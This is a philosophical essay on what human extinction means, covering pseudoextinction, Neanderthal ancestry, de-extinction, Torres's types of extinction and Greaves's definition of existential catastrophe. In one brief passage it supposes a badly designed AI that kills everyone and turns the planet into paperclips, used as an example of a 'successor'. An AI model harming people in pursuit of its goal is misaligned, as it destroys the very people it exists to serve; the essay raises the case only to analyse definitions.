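# Defining human extinction: does it matter whether we leave successors?

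## When is a species extinct, and does it matter whether it left descendants?

Human extinction is the end of our species, *Homo sapiens*. Biologists count a species as extinct once its last member has died. Palaeontologists, who mostly study species that are gone, also distinguish species that died out from species that disappeared because their descendants had evolved into something else. Anyone who asks whether human extinction would be bad needs the same distinction, since the inhabitants of some later age may be our descendants, changed beyond recognition, or may be minds that humans built.

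The dodo, a flightless pigeon of Mauritius, died out in the seventeenth century, within decades of the first Dutch settlement there, and left no living descendants. *Homo heidelbergensis*, an early human species, has no living members either, so both would be listed as extinct. But *Phylogeny, ancestors, and anagenesis in the hominin fossil record* (Parins-Fukuchi, Greiner and colleagues, 2019) presents a family tree, based on fossils, in which *Homo heidelbergensis* was the direct ancestor of both *Homo sapiens* and the Neanderthals. If that tree is right, the species disappeared because its descendants evolved into later species, including ours, and this need not have been a disaster for anyone.

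*Homo sapiens* will presumably disappear too. In *The Role of Extinction in Evolution*, Raup (1995) estimated from fossil marine animals that a species lasts about four million years on average. He thought even this was probably too high, because successful and widespread species dominate the fossil record. The figure leaves open whether we will die out without descendants, like the dodo, or leave successor species, as *Homo heidelbergensis* may have done. A definition of human extinction that doesn't distinguish these outcomes will not help anyone say what there is to fear.

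### Some terms

A *lineage* is a line of ancestors and descendants followed through time. A *successor* is a later being whose relation to humans makes it count as carrying on from them. Philosophers disagree about what that relation is, but it need not be birth. A *digital mind* is a mind that runs on computer hardware, whether copied from a brain or built from scratch. An *upload* is a digital mind made by scanning and emulating a particular person's brain.

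In ethics, a being has *moral status* if it matters morally in its own right, as a dog does and a car does not. A thing has *final value* if it is valuable for its own sake, not merely for what it brings about. Friendship is the usual example, and money is the usual contrast.

The philosopher Émile P. Torres separates *Going Extinct*, the process of dying out, from *Being Extinct*, the state of no longer existing. The dodo spent some decades Going Extinct because of hunters, rats and pigs, and has been in the state of Being Extinct ever since. People who think human extinction would be bad may have either in mind. *Homo heidelbergensis* shows that a species can be in the state of Being Extinct without an obvious process of Going Extinct, since there may never have been a time when its members would have noticed that they were dying out.

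### The death of the last member

Even the ordinary definition of extinction needs careful wording. Odenbaugh (2023), in *Philosophy and ethics of de-extinction*, compares two versions. A dictionary of ecology defines a species as extinct when it has no member living at the present time, while the palaeobiologist Michael Hannah says it becomes extinct when its last individual dies. Odenbaugh prefers Hannah's version because of the narrow-leafed campion, a Siberian plant. Researchers grew fertile plants from campion fruit tissue that had lain in permafrost for 30,000 years. If a species survived only as dormant tissue like this, it would have no living plants, so it would count as extinct under the dictionary's definition until new plants were grown from the tissue, whereas under Hannah's it would never have been extinct.

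Under the rule, a few extinctions have a known date and place. The last known aurochs, the wild ancestor of domestic cattle, died in Poland in 1627. The last passenger pigeon, Martha, died in the Cincinnati Zoo in 1914.

Some philosophers think the important event had already happened by then. In *Extinction, resolved*, a post on the blog Extinct, the philosopher of biology Leonard Finkelman calls a species *functionally* extinct when its members can no longer, in practice, perpetuate any lineage. A sexually reproducing species reaches that point when only one sex or one animal remains. Passenger pigeons were functionally extinct before Martha died. If all humans became sterile, humanity would be functionally extinct even with billions of people still alive. The environmental philosopher Thom van Dooren goes further and objects to any search for a single moment of extinction. He speaks of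 a "dull edge of extinction", which *Extinction*, an episode of the philosophy podcast Overthink, describes as the slow unravelling of a species' way of life and of its relations with other species.

Functional extinction and the dull edge both concern *when* a declining species ends. Neither distinguishes the dodo from *Homo heidelbergensis*, and the second case is harder for the ordinary rule than it looks. Suppose a taxonomist picks some shape of the jaw as the boundary between *Homo heidelbergensis* and what came after. In principle, there was then a last individual on the old side of the boundary. She may well have died a grandmother, among relatives who looked just like her. By the rule, a species became extinct the day she died, but no one present could have known it, and it is hard to say what was lost apart from that one individual.

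### True extinction and pseudoextinction

Biologists reserve the term *true extinction* for the end of a lineage that leaves no descendants. When a species disappears because it has evolved into a different species, they call it *pseudoextinction*, or phyletic extinction.

Robert J. O'Hara, in *Extinction and pseudoextinction* (1993), a message to an email list for the historical sciences, explained the difference between the two using languages. Nobody now grows up speaking Latin or the old languages of Tasmania. But Latin diversified into Italian, Spanish, French and other languages, while the Tasmanian languages left no daughter languages. A linguist who counted both as having died out would miscalculate how often languages die.

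O'Hara was commenting on the diagram in Charles Darwin's *On the Origin of Species*. It starts at the bottom with eleven species of one genus, lettered from A to L. Lines rise from them, some forking and others stopping short. At the top, fourteen thousand generations later, there are fifteen species. Eight descend from A, six from I, and one, scarcely altered, from F. Darwin calls A and I extinct because new species have replaced them. He says the species between A and I, except F, are also extinct, but adds that they "have left no descendants". Darwin Online's comparison of the editions from 1859 to 1872 shows that he never changed the phrase. In present-day terms, two of the eleven species are pseudoextinct, eight are truly extinct, and F more or less survives.

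Darwin used the eight to make a point about classification. Because the intermediate species have died out, the descendants of A and the descendants of I look like two separate genera, or even two subfamilies. More relevant to human extinction is his view that improved descendants tend to "supplant and exterminate" the parent form, since close relatives compete hardest for the same resources. Later biologists have doubted that competition matters so much. George Gaylord Simpson, as Raup recounts, thought it only rarely caused a species' extinction. But a species could still be wiped out by its own thriving descendants, so calling it pseudoextinct means only that it left descendants and leaves open how its old members died.

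### Where a taxonomist draws the line

New species arise in two ways. In *anagenesis* a whole lineage changes over time without splitting. In *cladogenesis* a lineage splits.

With anagenesis, the number of pseudoextinctions depends on how a lineage is divided into named species. A small mammal's average molar might grow from four millimetres to six over a million years, without the lineage branching. In every generation the young plainly belong to the same species as their parents. Yet fossils from the beginning and the end look like two species, and a palaeontologist may well name them as two. Species divided from a single lineage in this way are called *chronospecies*. If she divides the lineage at five millimetres, one species goes pseudoextinct halfway through. A colleague who divides it at four and a half and again at five and a half finds two pseudoextinctions. Someone who holds that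 an unbranched lineage is one species, however much it changes, finds none, even though the animals lived and died in the same way in all three cases.

Whether an early form and a late one count as one species or two often depends on which fossils survive. Carr (2026), in the teaching notes *Evolutionary species and chronospecies*, points out that biologists who can see the connection between the two forms will assign both to a single species. If part of the fossil record is missing, they may name the forms separately, and the early form then "undergoes a 'pseudoextinction'" when it evolves into the late one. *Australopithecus anamensis* may be an example. Parins-Fukuchi and colleagues describe it as the direct ancestor of *Australopithecus afarensis*, the species of the famous skeleton Lucy.

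Darwin saw the difficulty in his own diagram. Small numbered letters break up its rising lines to mark forms distinct enough for a naturalist to record, but he warned that "these breaks are imaginary, and might have been inserted anywhere" (Darwin Online text). He also allowed for lineages that change without branching, and gave as examples the English racehorse and the pointer, which had both slowly diverged from their original stock.

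If our descendants change gradually and all together, the date on which *Homo sapiens* becomes extinct is up to whoever names the species, and it would be odd if something of great moral weight happened on that date. The earliest and latest generations could still differ in ways that matter, just as a child and an adult differ greatly even though a child becomes an adult on no particular day. Distant descendants might lack something we care about very much, even though no single generation lost it. But then the loss that matters would be of that thing, and the change of species name would be at most a rough sign of it.

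Cladogenesis raises a different problem, which depends on what happens to the parent species after the split. Sometimes the parent divides into two new daughter species and no longer exists as a separate species. Biologists call this *bifurcation*, and the parent is pseudoextinct. In *budding*, a small population branches off and changes while the main population stays the same, so the parent and offshoot live at the same time. If the parent dies out a hundred thousand years later, its last members leave no descendants, even though the offshoot is doing well.

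The usual definitions disagree about whether that parent has gone truly extinct. On O'Hara's wording it has not, because it has modified descendants. In *The importance of phylogenetic analysis for the assessment of species turnover* (1993), J. David Archibald reserves "pseudoextinction" for ancestral species that disappear during speciation. By that standard the parent's end looks like true extinction, since the speciation was over long before. Fossils can easily mislead here. Frozen Evolution's online chapter *True extinctions, dying out of species, are sometimes difficult to distinguish* gives the example of a species in which one population turns into a new species while the others, unchanged, die out at about the same time. If no one finds the old and new forms side by side, palaeontologists will probably record a pseudoextinction, although most of the species died out.

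Human successors such as uploads, or people with heavily edited genes, would presumably arise by budding, starting as a small group alongside everyone else. If everyone else then died out, O'Hara's definition would let us say that *Homo sapiens* was only pseudoextinct, because an offshoot remained. That would be misleading, since the great majority of people would not have become successors and their families would have ended with them.

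Splitting also seems to be the more common way for species to begin. *Punctuated equilibria remains the dominant pattern of morphospecies origin* (2025) uses the dates in published family trees for 30 groups of organisms, covering 497 species, to estimate how many arose this way. If an older species was still alive after its younger relative appeared, the lineage must have split, since a lineage that changed without splitting (anagenesis) would not have left the old form behind. On a straightforward reading of the dates, at least 79% of the species arose by splitting. The figure was still 57% under the strict assumption that species from the same layer of rock may not have lived at the same time. Gaps in the fossil record bias such counts towards anagenesis, because an ancestor that lived on without leaving fossils looks like an ancestor that changed. Anagenesis does occur, but it is a poor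 model for most of the history of life.

### What the difference does to a count

Archibald's paper shows how much the distinction can matter in practice. He studied the mammals of western North America around the time the non-avian dinosaurs died out. Mammal genera appeared and disappeared fastest in the early Paleocene, just after the dinosaurs died out, and he wanted to know how many of the disappearances were true extinctions.

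For this Archibald needed a reliable sequence of rock layers and a cladogram (a branching diagram of species based on the new traits they share) for each group. Most species on a cladogram have some new trait unique to them, which suggests they are not the ancestors of their neighbours, since descendants would be expected to inherit it. He calls the few species without such a trait *metaspecies* and treats them as potential ancestors of the species with which they share a branching point. When a metaspecies vanishes through speciation, he counts it as a pseudoextinction.

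He began by combining one hypothetical cladogram with three hypothetical fossil sequences, to see what would follow if species arose by bifurcation, budding or anagenesis. The extinction counts differed widely. In the worst case, a palaeontologist who treated every disappearance as a true extinction would count four times as many true extinctions as had occurred, and might report a mass extinction that never happened.

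He then examined real animals from three groups: the taeniodonts, the taeniolabidids (members of a rodent-like order, the multituberculates) and the periptychids, which were early hoofed mammals. Almost 25% of the early Paleocene species disappearances in his sample were pseudoextinctions. Counting them as true extinctions would therefore overstate true extinction by a little under a third, giving 100 for every 75 or so. This is much less than the factor of four, which was a hypothetical warning. The 25% figure is still uncertain, because it comes from only three groups and because a metaspecies is only a possible ancestor. Its anatomy cannot prove the relationship.

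O'Hara reports a broader estimate by the palaeontologists Andrew Smith and Colin Patterson, who suggested in 1988 that as many as a third of the extinctions in the large fossil compilations are pseudoextinctions. "Pseudoextinction" also has a second use, which Archibald asks readers to keep separate from his own. A group can "disappear" because taxonomists defined it to exclude some of its descendants, even if no lineage changed or ended at the time. O'Hara's example is dinosaurs, which are extinct only if birds are not counted as dinosaurs. Similarly, someone who defines "humanity" to exclude whatever we turn into can conclude from the definition alone that we will go extinct.

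### The Neanderthals

Neanderthals lived in Europe and western Asia until around 40,000 years ago. No Neanderthal population exists today, so by the usual definition they are extinct. But before they vanished, some had children with *Homo sapiens*, and people with ancestry from outside Africa inherited roughly 1 to 2% of their DNA from Neanderthals. Most people of African ancestry have a smaller share.

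That percentage means that if you traced each stretch of a Finnish or Japanese person's genome back through some two thousand generations, one or two of every hundred stretches would pass through a Neanderthal ancestor. Different people carry different Neanderthal stretches, so humanity as a whole has more of the Neanderthal genome than any one person does.

Neanderthals have billions of living descendants in the ordinary family sense. If true extinction requires a lineage that leaves no descendants, they are not truly extinct. Yet they are not a case of one species turning into another either, because they did not become *Homo sapiens*. Parins-Fukuchi and colleagues treat the two as sister species descended from the same parent species, and modern humans already existed when the two interbred. In Odenbaugh's view, the interbreeding does not change our own classification. We are still *Homo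 sapiens*, much as the brown bears of certain Alaskan islands are still brown bears, although they have polar bear mitochondria and a trace of polar bear ancestry in the rest of their DNA.

The most accurate description is probably that nearly all Neanderthal lines ended and a few continued within another species. Leaving descendants is then a matter of degree, so any definition of extinction that depends on it will need a threshold, and it is not obvious how to choose one in a principled way. Nor is it obvious that genes are the right thing to measure. The Neanderthals made tools and looked after their injured, and whatever they taught their children is gone, apart from what archaeologists can piece together. The survival of 2% of a genome may count for something to someone who cares about family lines, but it will be little consolation to someone who valued the Neanderthals for their way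 of life.

### Does extinction have to be permanent?

Whether a lost species could come back is a separate question from what comes after it. In *The Origin of Species*, Darwin's chapter on the succession of life includes the heading "Species once lost do not reappear". He presented this as a fact about the world, but others have thought it part of what "extinct" means. If "extinct" means gone for good, then de-extinction, the project of recreating lost species by breeding, cloning or editing genes, is impossible by definition.

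Odenbaugh's simplest reply is that if someone brings a species back, we were wrong to call it extinct. We are sometimes wrong. Ornithologists had not seen the black-browed babbler for 170 years when one turned up in Borneo in 2020. But there were babblers in Borneo the whole time, whereas there have been no mammoths anywhere for about 4,000 years. If a laboratory produced a real mammoth next year, Odenbaugh's reply would commit us to saying that mammoths were not extinct in 1900, which makes a truth about 1900 depend on what geneticists did much later. He also considers the worry that we could never declare any species extinct, and answers that no one can recover information from DNA after about 1.5 million years. That limit rules out bringing back species that died out before then, but it does not rule out bringing back the mammoth.

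A better solution is to allow several senses of "extinct". Delord's *The nature of extinction* (2007) analyses the criteria and degrees of extinction, including the apparent paradox of "resurrected" species. Finkelman's 2018 conference abstract, *On the Death of Species*, sets out the three senses that Delord distinguished. A species is functionally extinct when it no longer contributes to the processes of its ecosystem, demographically extinct when it has no living members, and finally extinct when the information needed to propagate it has vanished. In these terms, the mammoth has been demographically extinct for 4,000 years but is not yet finally extinct, because geneticists can read its genome. If they revive it, it will still be true that the mammoth was demographically extinct in 1900. Writers use these labels inconsistently. In *Extinction, resolved*, Finkelman calls the loss of information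 "substantial" extinction and notes that others have used "final extinction" for the death of every member. Torres uses "final extinction" for the permanent disappearance of *Homo sapiens* with no successors in its place.

The scheme applies fairly easily to humans. Clinics keep very large numbers of frozen human embryos, and many disks store human genomes. If every living person died tomorrow, *Homo sapiens* would be demographically extinct. It would not be even that on a view like that of the de-extinction researcher Ben Novak, who would count viable single cells as members of a species in torpor. The information would still exist for as long as the freezers ran. But it is unclear who would revive us, as we might revive mammoths. Whether human extinction is permanent may depend on whether anyone is left who can reverse it and wants to.

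A deeper objection to de-extinction comes from a view about what species are. On the now predominant view among philosophers of biology, as Finkelman notes in Extinct's *Of Endlings*, a species is a particular thing with a history. That makes it more like a single organism or a family than like a chemical element such as gold, which is anything with atomic number 79, wherever and whenever it occurs. The objection is that a species can evolve only if its members inherit traits, and they can inherit traits only if each generation is causally connected with the one before. A laboratory herd would have no such connection with the last mammoths of Wrangel Island, so on this argument it would not be part of the same species, however closely it resembled them.

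Odenbaugh rejects the claim that recreated mammoths would lack a connection to the extinct ones. A baby conceived by in vitro fertilisation belongs to *Homo sapiens* as much as anyone does. People assisted the baby's conception, and he thinks they would be assisting the mammoth's reproduction in the same way. The comparison works well for cloning from a preserved cell, where a physical part of the old animal goes into the new one. It works less well for gene editing, where someone reads a sequence from old bone, stores it as data, and writes pieces of it into an elephant's cells. If that connection is enough, a lineage can pass through a computer file. That view is not foolish, but it is a much larger claim than the one about the baby, and anyone who accepts it has gone some way towards accepting that an upload could belong to a human lineage.

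Siipi and Finkelman (2017), in *The extinction and de-extinction of species*, conclude that these questions cannot be settled separately, because a person's view of species and extinction determines what they can say about de-extinction, and vice versa. They compare several accounts of what a de-extinction project would produce. On the replication account, the new animals are copies that do not belong to the original species, which stays extinct. This fits the idea that extinction is final. On the literal resurrection account, the new animals do belong to the species, and its extinction has been reversed. This account requires that extinction not be final, and it fits *phenetic* concepts of species, which sort organisms by overall similarity. A compromise account holds that the animals belong to the species even though it remains extinct, but Siipi and Finkelman find this incompatible with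 every species concept they consider.

This became a public dispute in April 2025, when Colossal Biosciences, an American company, announced that it had brought back the dire wolf, a large North American canid that disappeared more than 10,000 years ago. Its scientists had compared ancient dire wolf DNA with that of the grey wolf, made 20 edits to 14 genes in grey wolf cells, and used dogs as surrogate mothers to produce three white pups. Many biologists replied that the pups were grey wolves with a few changes, and the canid specialists of the International Union for Conservation of Nature declared that they were neither dire wolves nor adequate substitutes for them. Beth Shapiro, the company's chief scientist, defended the name using a morphological concept of species, under which an animal that looks like a dire wolf is a dire wolf. The two sides largely agreed about what was in the pups'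 cells but disagreed about what makes an animal a member of a species, as one would expect from Siipi and Finkelman's analysis.

On any species concept that requires descent, Colossal's claim fails or nearly fails, because the pups have only a handful of variants copied from the dire wolf. They resemble the dire wolf in size and coat but do not descend from it. We, by contrast, descend from *Homo heidelbergensis* but do not closely resemble it. Anyone who hopes that humanity will continue in some later being has to decide whether to care about descent, resemblance, both or neither. Biologists' species concepts don't settle the question, because they differ on it.

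## In which ways could Homo sapiens come to an end?

Even if biologists settled their disagreement over species concepts, and everyone agreed which beings belong to *Homo sapiens*, people could still disagree about what it takes for a species to end, and therefore about whether a given future contains our extinction. Some would say it is enough that no humans are left. Others would also require that no humans ever return, or that nothing takes our place.

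It is hard to judge these requirements in the abstract, so it helps to have some cases. Here are six futures:

1. Births stop. The last human dies, and nothing takes our place.
2. Our descendants evolve, or engineer themselves, into another species, and no *Homo sapiens* remain.
3. Everyone uploads. Computers run emulations of all our brains, and no biological humans remain.
4. Humans die, and conscious AI systems carry on.
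5. Humans die, and AI systems carry on that are equally capable but have no experiences at all.
6. Humans die out, and a thousand years later machines re-create them from stored cells.

If births stopped, humanity could end without violence, though it would take decades. In *Human Extinction*, the demographers Swanson and Tayman (2025) project that if society collapsed and nobody had more children, our species could be extinct around 2089. That date depends heavily on the collapse, because a baby born in 2025 would then be only 64, and in an orderly decline some of the last children would live past 100. Until the last person died, humanity would be functionally extinct, in Finkelman's sense, but not yet extinct. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) makes the same distinction.

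*AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020), a research agenda, leaves open whether humanity would be extinct if no biological humans remained but emulations of them continued to operate. Much of the difficulty comes from the word "humanity". It is easier to say whether *Homo sapiens* would have ended. An emulation has no cells or body, so it is not a member of our species on any ordinary species concept. Even someone who thinks a lineage can continue through a computer file can say that the lineage is no longer *Homo sapiens*. The species would therefore have come to an end in this future, though what kind of end is a separate question.

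### Minimal, terminal and final extinction

Let N(t) be the number of members of *Homo sapiens* alive at time t. N(t) is about eight billion today and was zero for nearly all of Earth's history, before our species appeared.

On the *minimal* definition, *Homo sapiens* is extinct at a time t₂ if it has no living members then (N(t₂) = 0) but had some at an earlier time t₁ (N(t₁) > 0). Without the second condition, the species would have counted as extinct before it first appeared. The definition applies to humans the ordinary rule that a species goes extinct when its last member dies. In *‘Humanity’*, the philosopher Elizabeth Finneron-Burns grants that this rule is simple and easy to apply, but questions whether "humanity" is merely another name for the species.

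*Terminal* extinction is permanent, meaning that there is some date T such that N(t) = 0 at every time t after T. The term comes from the Salon article *AI and the threat of "human extinction"* (Torres, 2023). Torres describes it as our dying out forever and suggests that most people have this in mind when they hear "human extinction".

*Final* extinction is terminal extinction without successors. Let S(t) be the number of successors alive at time t. Then final extinction occurs if there is some date T such that N(t) = 0 and S(t) = 0 at every time t after T.

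Every final extinction is also terminal, and every terminal extinction is also minimal, but the converses are false. If machines re-create us after a thousand years, our extinction will have been minimal but not terminal. If conscious machines carry on after the last human dies, our extinction will have been terminal but not final.

Judging that an extinction is terminal also requires more knowledge than judging that it has happened. A visitor might land on Earth five hundred years into the thousand-year gap, find no humans, and conclude that *Homo sapiens* is extinct. On the minimal definition she is right, whatever happens later. If she adds that the extinction is terminal, she is wrong, because humans will return five hundred years after her visit. She could not have learned this from any survey of the planet, although a working clinic full of frozen cells should have made her less sure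 that the extinction was terminal.

Torres used these terms differently in earlier writing. In the comments under Daily Nous' *What Do Philosophers Think About Human Extinction?*, a philosophy news site's post inviting readers to take a survey, Torres explained that most of the questions concerned "terminal extinction", meaning that the population dwindles to zero, this remains the case forever, and "we leave no successors". Torres has since moved the last condition to the definition of final extinction. A future in which everyone uploads therefore counts as terminal extinction on the later usage but not on the earlier one. Survey respondents who said that terminal extinction would be terrible were not thereby judging such a future.

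In the chapter "What Is Human Extinction?" of the 2023 book *Human Extinction*, Torres counts at least six types. Besides terminal and final extinction, these include *phyletic* extinction, in which *Homo sapiens* becomes a new species (biologists call this pseudoextinction), and *normative* extinction, in which we have successors who lack something they ought to have. Two more useful labels are *demographic* extinction, which in Delord's sense is extinction under the minimal definition, and *premature* extinction, which comes too early by some standard.

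### When the successors die out too

The definition of final extinction is unclear about timing when our successors later die out too. If the last human dies in the year 3000 and the machines that replaced us last until the year 5000, it is unclear when final extinction happened.

Final extinction can't have happened in 3000, because humanity had machine successors for the next two thousand years. One might conclude that it never happened at all, since *Homo sapiens* had successors when it ended, whatever became of them afterwards. This reading keeps the focus on our species, but it has the strange result that humanity escaped final extinction even though, by the year 6000, the world is as empty as if nothing had ever followed us. The result would be the same if the machines had broken down after a week.

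The formal definition gives a different answer. Any date T after which there are neither humans nor successors satisfies it, and the earliest such date is 5000. In general, final extinction happens when the last human or the last successor dies, whichever comes later. If the machines last a week after we die, it happens at the end of that week, which seems about right.

On this definition, *Homo sapiens* can undergo final extinction two thousand years after its last member died. This sounds less odd if we think of a lineage rather than a species. *Homo heidelbergensis* disappeared long ago, but if it was our ancestor, its lineage will end only when ours does. Final extinction in this sense is the end of everything that carries on from us, and the death of the last human is one step towards it.

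Greaves (2023), in *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, notes that humanity will go extinct at some point in any case, if only because the heat death of the universe will eventually leave no usable energy. Successors will presumably meet the same fate. On this reading, then, all six futures end in final extinction and differ only in how long it takes to arrive. It is therefore better to ask when final extinction would come, or whether it would come within a set period, than whether it would come at all. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* similarly distinguishes avoiding extinction during a specified finite period from avoiding it eventually.

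The concept of premature extinction is useful here, but it needs a standard for what counts as premature. Suppose we die out ten million years from now. We would have outlasted Raup's average of about four million years for a species, but our extinction would still be very early compared with the time that physics would allow. Someone who thinks our species has a particular task to finish, such as a complete science, would judge by whether we had finished it. The date of extinction is the same under all three standards, so the number of years alone does not show whether it came too soon.

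### The six futures compared

The table below leaves out the very distant end of everything, so successors and re-created humans are assumed to survive for as long as anyone cares to consider. "Successor" means anything that comes after us, which is the wide sense Torres uses in the Salon article. Judging whether normative extinction has occurred requires choosing an attribute that successors ought to have, and the table uses consciousness.

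| Future | Minimal | Terminal | Final | Phyletic | Normative |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Births stop and nothing follows | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| 2. Descendants become another species | Yes | Yes | No | Yes, if the whole population changes | No, if they are conscious |
| 3. Everyone uploads | Yes | Yes | No | No | Only if uploads are not conscious |
| 4. Conscious AI remains | Yes | Yes | No | No | No |
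| 5. Only unconscious AI remains | Yes | Yes | No | No | Yes |
| 6. Humans die out and return | Yes | No | No | No | No |

All six futures are extinctions on the minimal definition, so someone told only that humans will be extinct in this sense learns very little about what to expect. Terminal extinction is slightly more informative because it excludes the future in which we come back. But it still covers both a future in which people gradually become something wiser and kinder and one in which everyone dies and nothing comes after.

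Some entries depend on choices that a reader might make differently. In Torres's own example of a new species, genetic engineers produce posthumans within a generation or two, and the remaining members of *Homo sapiens* later die out. Because this is budding, the extinction is not phyletic, though it is still terminal and still not final. The entries for the return from stored cells depend on the dispute over de-extinction. If the re-created people are only copies, the original extinction was terminal after all, and the copies are at most our successors. On Novak's view of viable cells, N(t) never reached zero.

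The most important choice is what counts as a successor. Torres clearly doesn't mean "anything that comes after us" literally, since the definition of final extinction refers to successors that "take our place". Read literally, the phrase would include beetles, which will very likely outlive us, and then even the future in which births stop would not involve final extinction. Torres still uses the term very broadly. In the Salon article, a badly designed AI that kills everyone and turns the planet into paperclips counts as our successor, so this case, which Torres calls a technological parricide, is terminal extinction but not final extinction. Many people will find that hard to accept, and will want a successor to have some closer relation to us than having killed us and survived. On a stricter view, futures with AI in them could move from "No" to "Yes" in the column for final extinction,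 depending on which relation is required.

*AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* suggests that it might be easier to agree on which scenarios are human extinction events, or at least on the goal of avoiding them all, than on which kinds of AI would be beneficial. That is plausible for the future in which births stop, but much less so for the others. People who wanted to avoid everything that anyone might call extinction would also have to rule out uploading and a good deal of genetic engineering.

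### Successors who lack something that matters

Normative extinction depends on what our successors are like, whereas final extinction depends only on whether we have any. In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom asked readers to imagine a highly advanced society containing structures more intricate and intelligent than anything on Earth today, in which nobody is conscious. Its machines might prove theorems, trade with one another and launch ships to other stars. It could look like a great success to a distant observer, but nothing that happened there would be good or bad for anyone.

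Torres explains the idea by comparing our world with one in which people behave exactly as we do, play music, write poems and go to the bar, but have no inner experience. Philosophers call such beings *zombies*. Many people think the world of zombies has no value at all. If they are right, replacing ourselves with unconscious machines would be no better than dying out and leaving nothing behind, although it would not be final extinction in Torres's sense. Torres reports this view to criticise the people who hold it, chiefly transhumanists, who hope to use technology to go beyond human biology. Torres objects that they worry about final and normative extinction but not about the disappearance of *Homo sapiens* itself.

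Normative extinction relative to an attribute A occurs when there are successors but they lack A. Terminal extinction can in principle be settled by counting, but normative extinction can't, because people who agree on every fact about the successors may disagree about which attribute matters. Consciousness is the obvious candidate, but another is having worthwhile aims. An AI that did nothing but make paperclips might be conscious, but most people would still consider its future worthless because it would have no worthwhile aims. If a conscious AI of this kind were our only successor, normative extinction would have occurred relative to worthwhile aims but not relative to consciousness.

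It is also possible that successors need not be conscious to matter morally. *Futures with Digital Minds* (2025), a survey of expert forecasts, defined a digital mind as any computer system with a capacity for subjective experience. This definition would include the conscious machines of the fourth future and exclude the machines of the fifth. The researchers acknowledged that it leaves out systems that lack experiences but have other morally significant mental capacities. They kept the definition narrow so that everyone would be forecasting the same things. Anyone who thinks such capacities exist, perhaps the capacity to have goals and act on reasons, will be slower to call the fifth future a normative extinction.

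It is also unclear what to say if only some successors have the attribute. If one machine in a million were conscious, nearly all the successors would lack consciousness, but the group as a whole would not. One would need a threshold, as with the Neanderthals' surviving DNA.

Rubén Mantella, in *La dictadura del futuro*, a critical essay on Torres's book, thinks normative extinction could happen while humans still existed. He separates the end of a species from the end of the properties we care about, and says that either could occur without the other. His example is the 1968 film *Planet of the Apes*, in which *Homo sapiens* survives but, as he sees it, humanity is lost. This goes further than the wording in Salon, where normative extinction requires successors. It also stretches the word "extinction" a long way. Something terrible has happened to *Homo sapiens* in the film, but N(t) never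 reaches zero, so it seems clearer to say that the species has lost something than that it is extinct.

### Extinction and existential catastrophe

Extinction is easy to confuse with *existential catastrophe*, which writers on the long-term future often have in mind instead. An existential catastrophe is, roughly, an event that destroys most of the value that the future could have had. *Clarifying existential risks and existential catastrophes*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, traces the idea to a 2002 paper in which Bostrom defined an existential risk as one whose outcome would "annihilate Earth-originating intelligent life or permanently and drastically curtail its potential". The second part of this definition covers catastrophes that leave survivors. Finneron-Burns quotes a later paper in which Bostrom counts a small human population eking out a miserable existence as one of them.

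The philosopher Toby Ord defines existential catastrophe as the destruction of humanity's long-term potential. In a passage quoted in the forum post *Are existential risks just about humanity*, he says that if we give rise to new kinds of moral agents, "humanity" in his definition should include them. If these agents can inherit our potential, the end of *Homo sapiens* need not destroy it. A common summary of Ord's view is therefore slightly too simple. The EA Forum entry *Human extinction* defines human extinction as the destruction of all members of *Homo sapiens* and lists it as one of the three main types of existential catastrophe in Ord's typology, along with an irreversible collapse of civilisation and an inescapable dystopia.

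In *Problems with Defining an Existential Risk*, an essay for the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies, Torres describes a scenario in which natural selection turns us, over millions of years, into a new species. This species, *Gedanken experimentus*, is wiser, fitter, more intelligent and more altruistic than we have ever been. *Homo sapiens* is gone, so anyone who equates existential catastrophe with human extinction has to call this outcome a catastrophe, even though it looks more like good news.

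Greaves examines the relation between the two ideas more systematically. Her first candidate definition equates existential catastrophe with the extinction of the human species. She rejects it for two reasons. First, extinction is inevitable eventually, so only early extinction could be the problem. Second, replacement by another kind of being need not be a catastrophe from an impartial point of view, provided the newcomers have the properties that made humans special, which she takes to be intelligence and sentience. Her improved version is "the premature extinction of Earth-originating, intelligent, sentient life". Bostrom's phrase lacks the word "sentient", which matters for the future with unconscious AI. The machines there are intelligent, so if they also count as life, intelligent life has not been annihilated, though its potential may well be ruined, but the sentient life in Greaves's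 definition has ended.

Even this version covers only extinctions, and Greaves wants a definition that also covers disasters people survive. She mentions a nuclear war or pandemic after which advanced civilisation never re-emerges, a permanent worldwide dictatorship, and climate change that permanently reduces the number of people the Earth can support. None of these would make N(t) zero. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* also argues that the collapse of civilisation does not imply extinction, because people live in many places and depend on modern infrastructure to different degrees.

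Her solution is to use extinction as a measuring stick. Let v be the expected value of the future as things stand, that is, the average value of the possible futures, weighted by how probable each one is. Let x be what the expected value would be if humanity went extinct immediately and painlessly, and let c be what it would be if some event occurred. The event is an existential catastrophe if

v − c > α(v − x),

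where α is some large fraction. Greaves suggests that 90% or 50% would be reasonable. In words, the event must cost a large part of what immediate extinction would cost.

With the invented values v = 100, x = 0 and α = ½, an event must reduce the future's value by more than 50 to count as an existential catastrophe. A permanent dictatorship that leaves the future worth 20 would qualify, even if nobody went extinct. If thriving conscious machines replaced *Homo sapiens* and left the future worth 90, the loss of 10 would be too small to qualify, even though the species would be gone forever. If humanity died out and returned from stored cells a thousand years later, the gap would remove 0.1 percent of the future's value, assuming humanity would otherwise have lasted a million years with its value spread evenly over them. By this definition, that is far from an existential catastrophe, although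 the deaths that began the gap might be the worst thing that had ever happened to anyone.

The definition of existential catastrophe uses expected value because actual value gives strange results. Helping someone across the road may change who meets whom, and so who is born, and one of those people may found a permanent dictatorship. Judged by actual value, helping would then be an existential catastrophe. Greaves thinks this is arguably only a little strange, but expected value avoids it because nobody could have foreseen the dictatorship.

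The method of calculating c also matters. Suppose everyone on Earth became sterile last year, and a laboratory discovers this tomorrow. The discovery should make anyone far more pessimistic, so if c is just the expected value given that news, the discovery counts as an existential catastrophe. But it only reveals a disaster that has already happened. Greaves, who discusses a similar case about a secretly permanent dictatorship, prefers a method called *counterfactual imaging*, in which one asks how the future would go if the event occurred, changing only what the event would cause. The discovery does not cause the sterility, so under this method it does not lower the expected value, and the catastrophe is the sterility itself.

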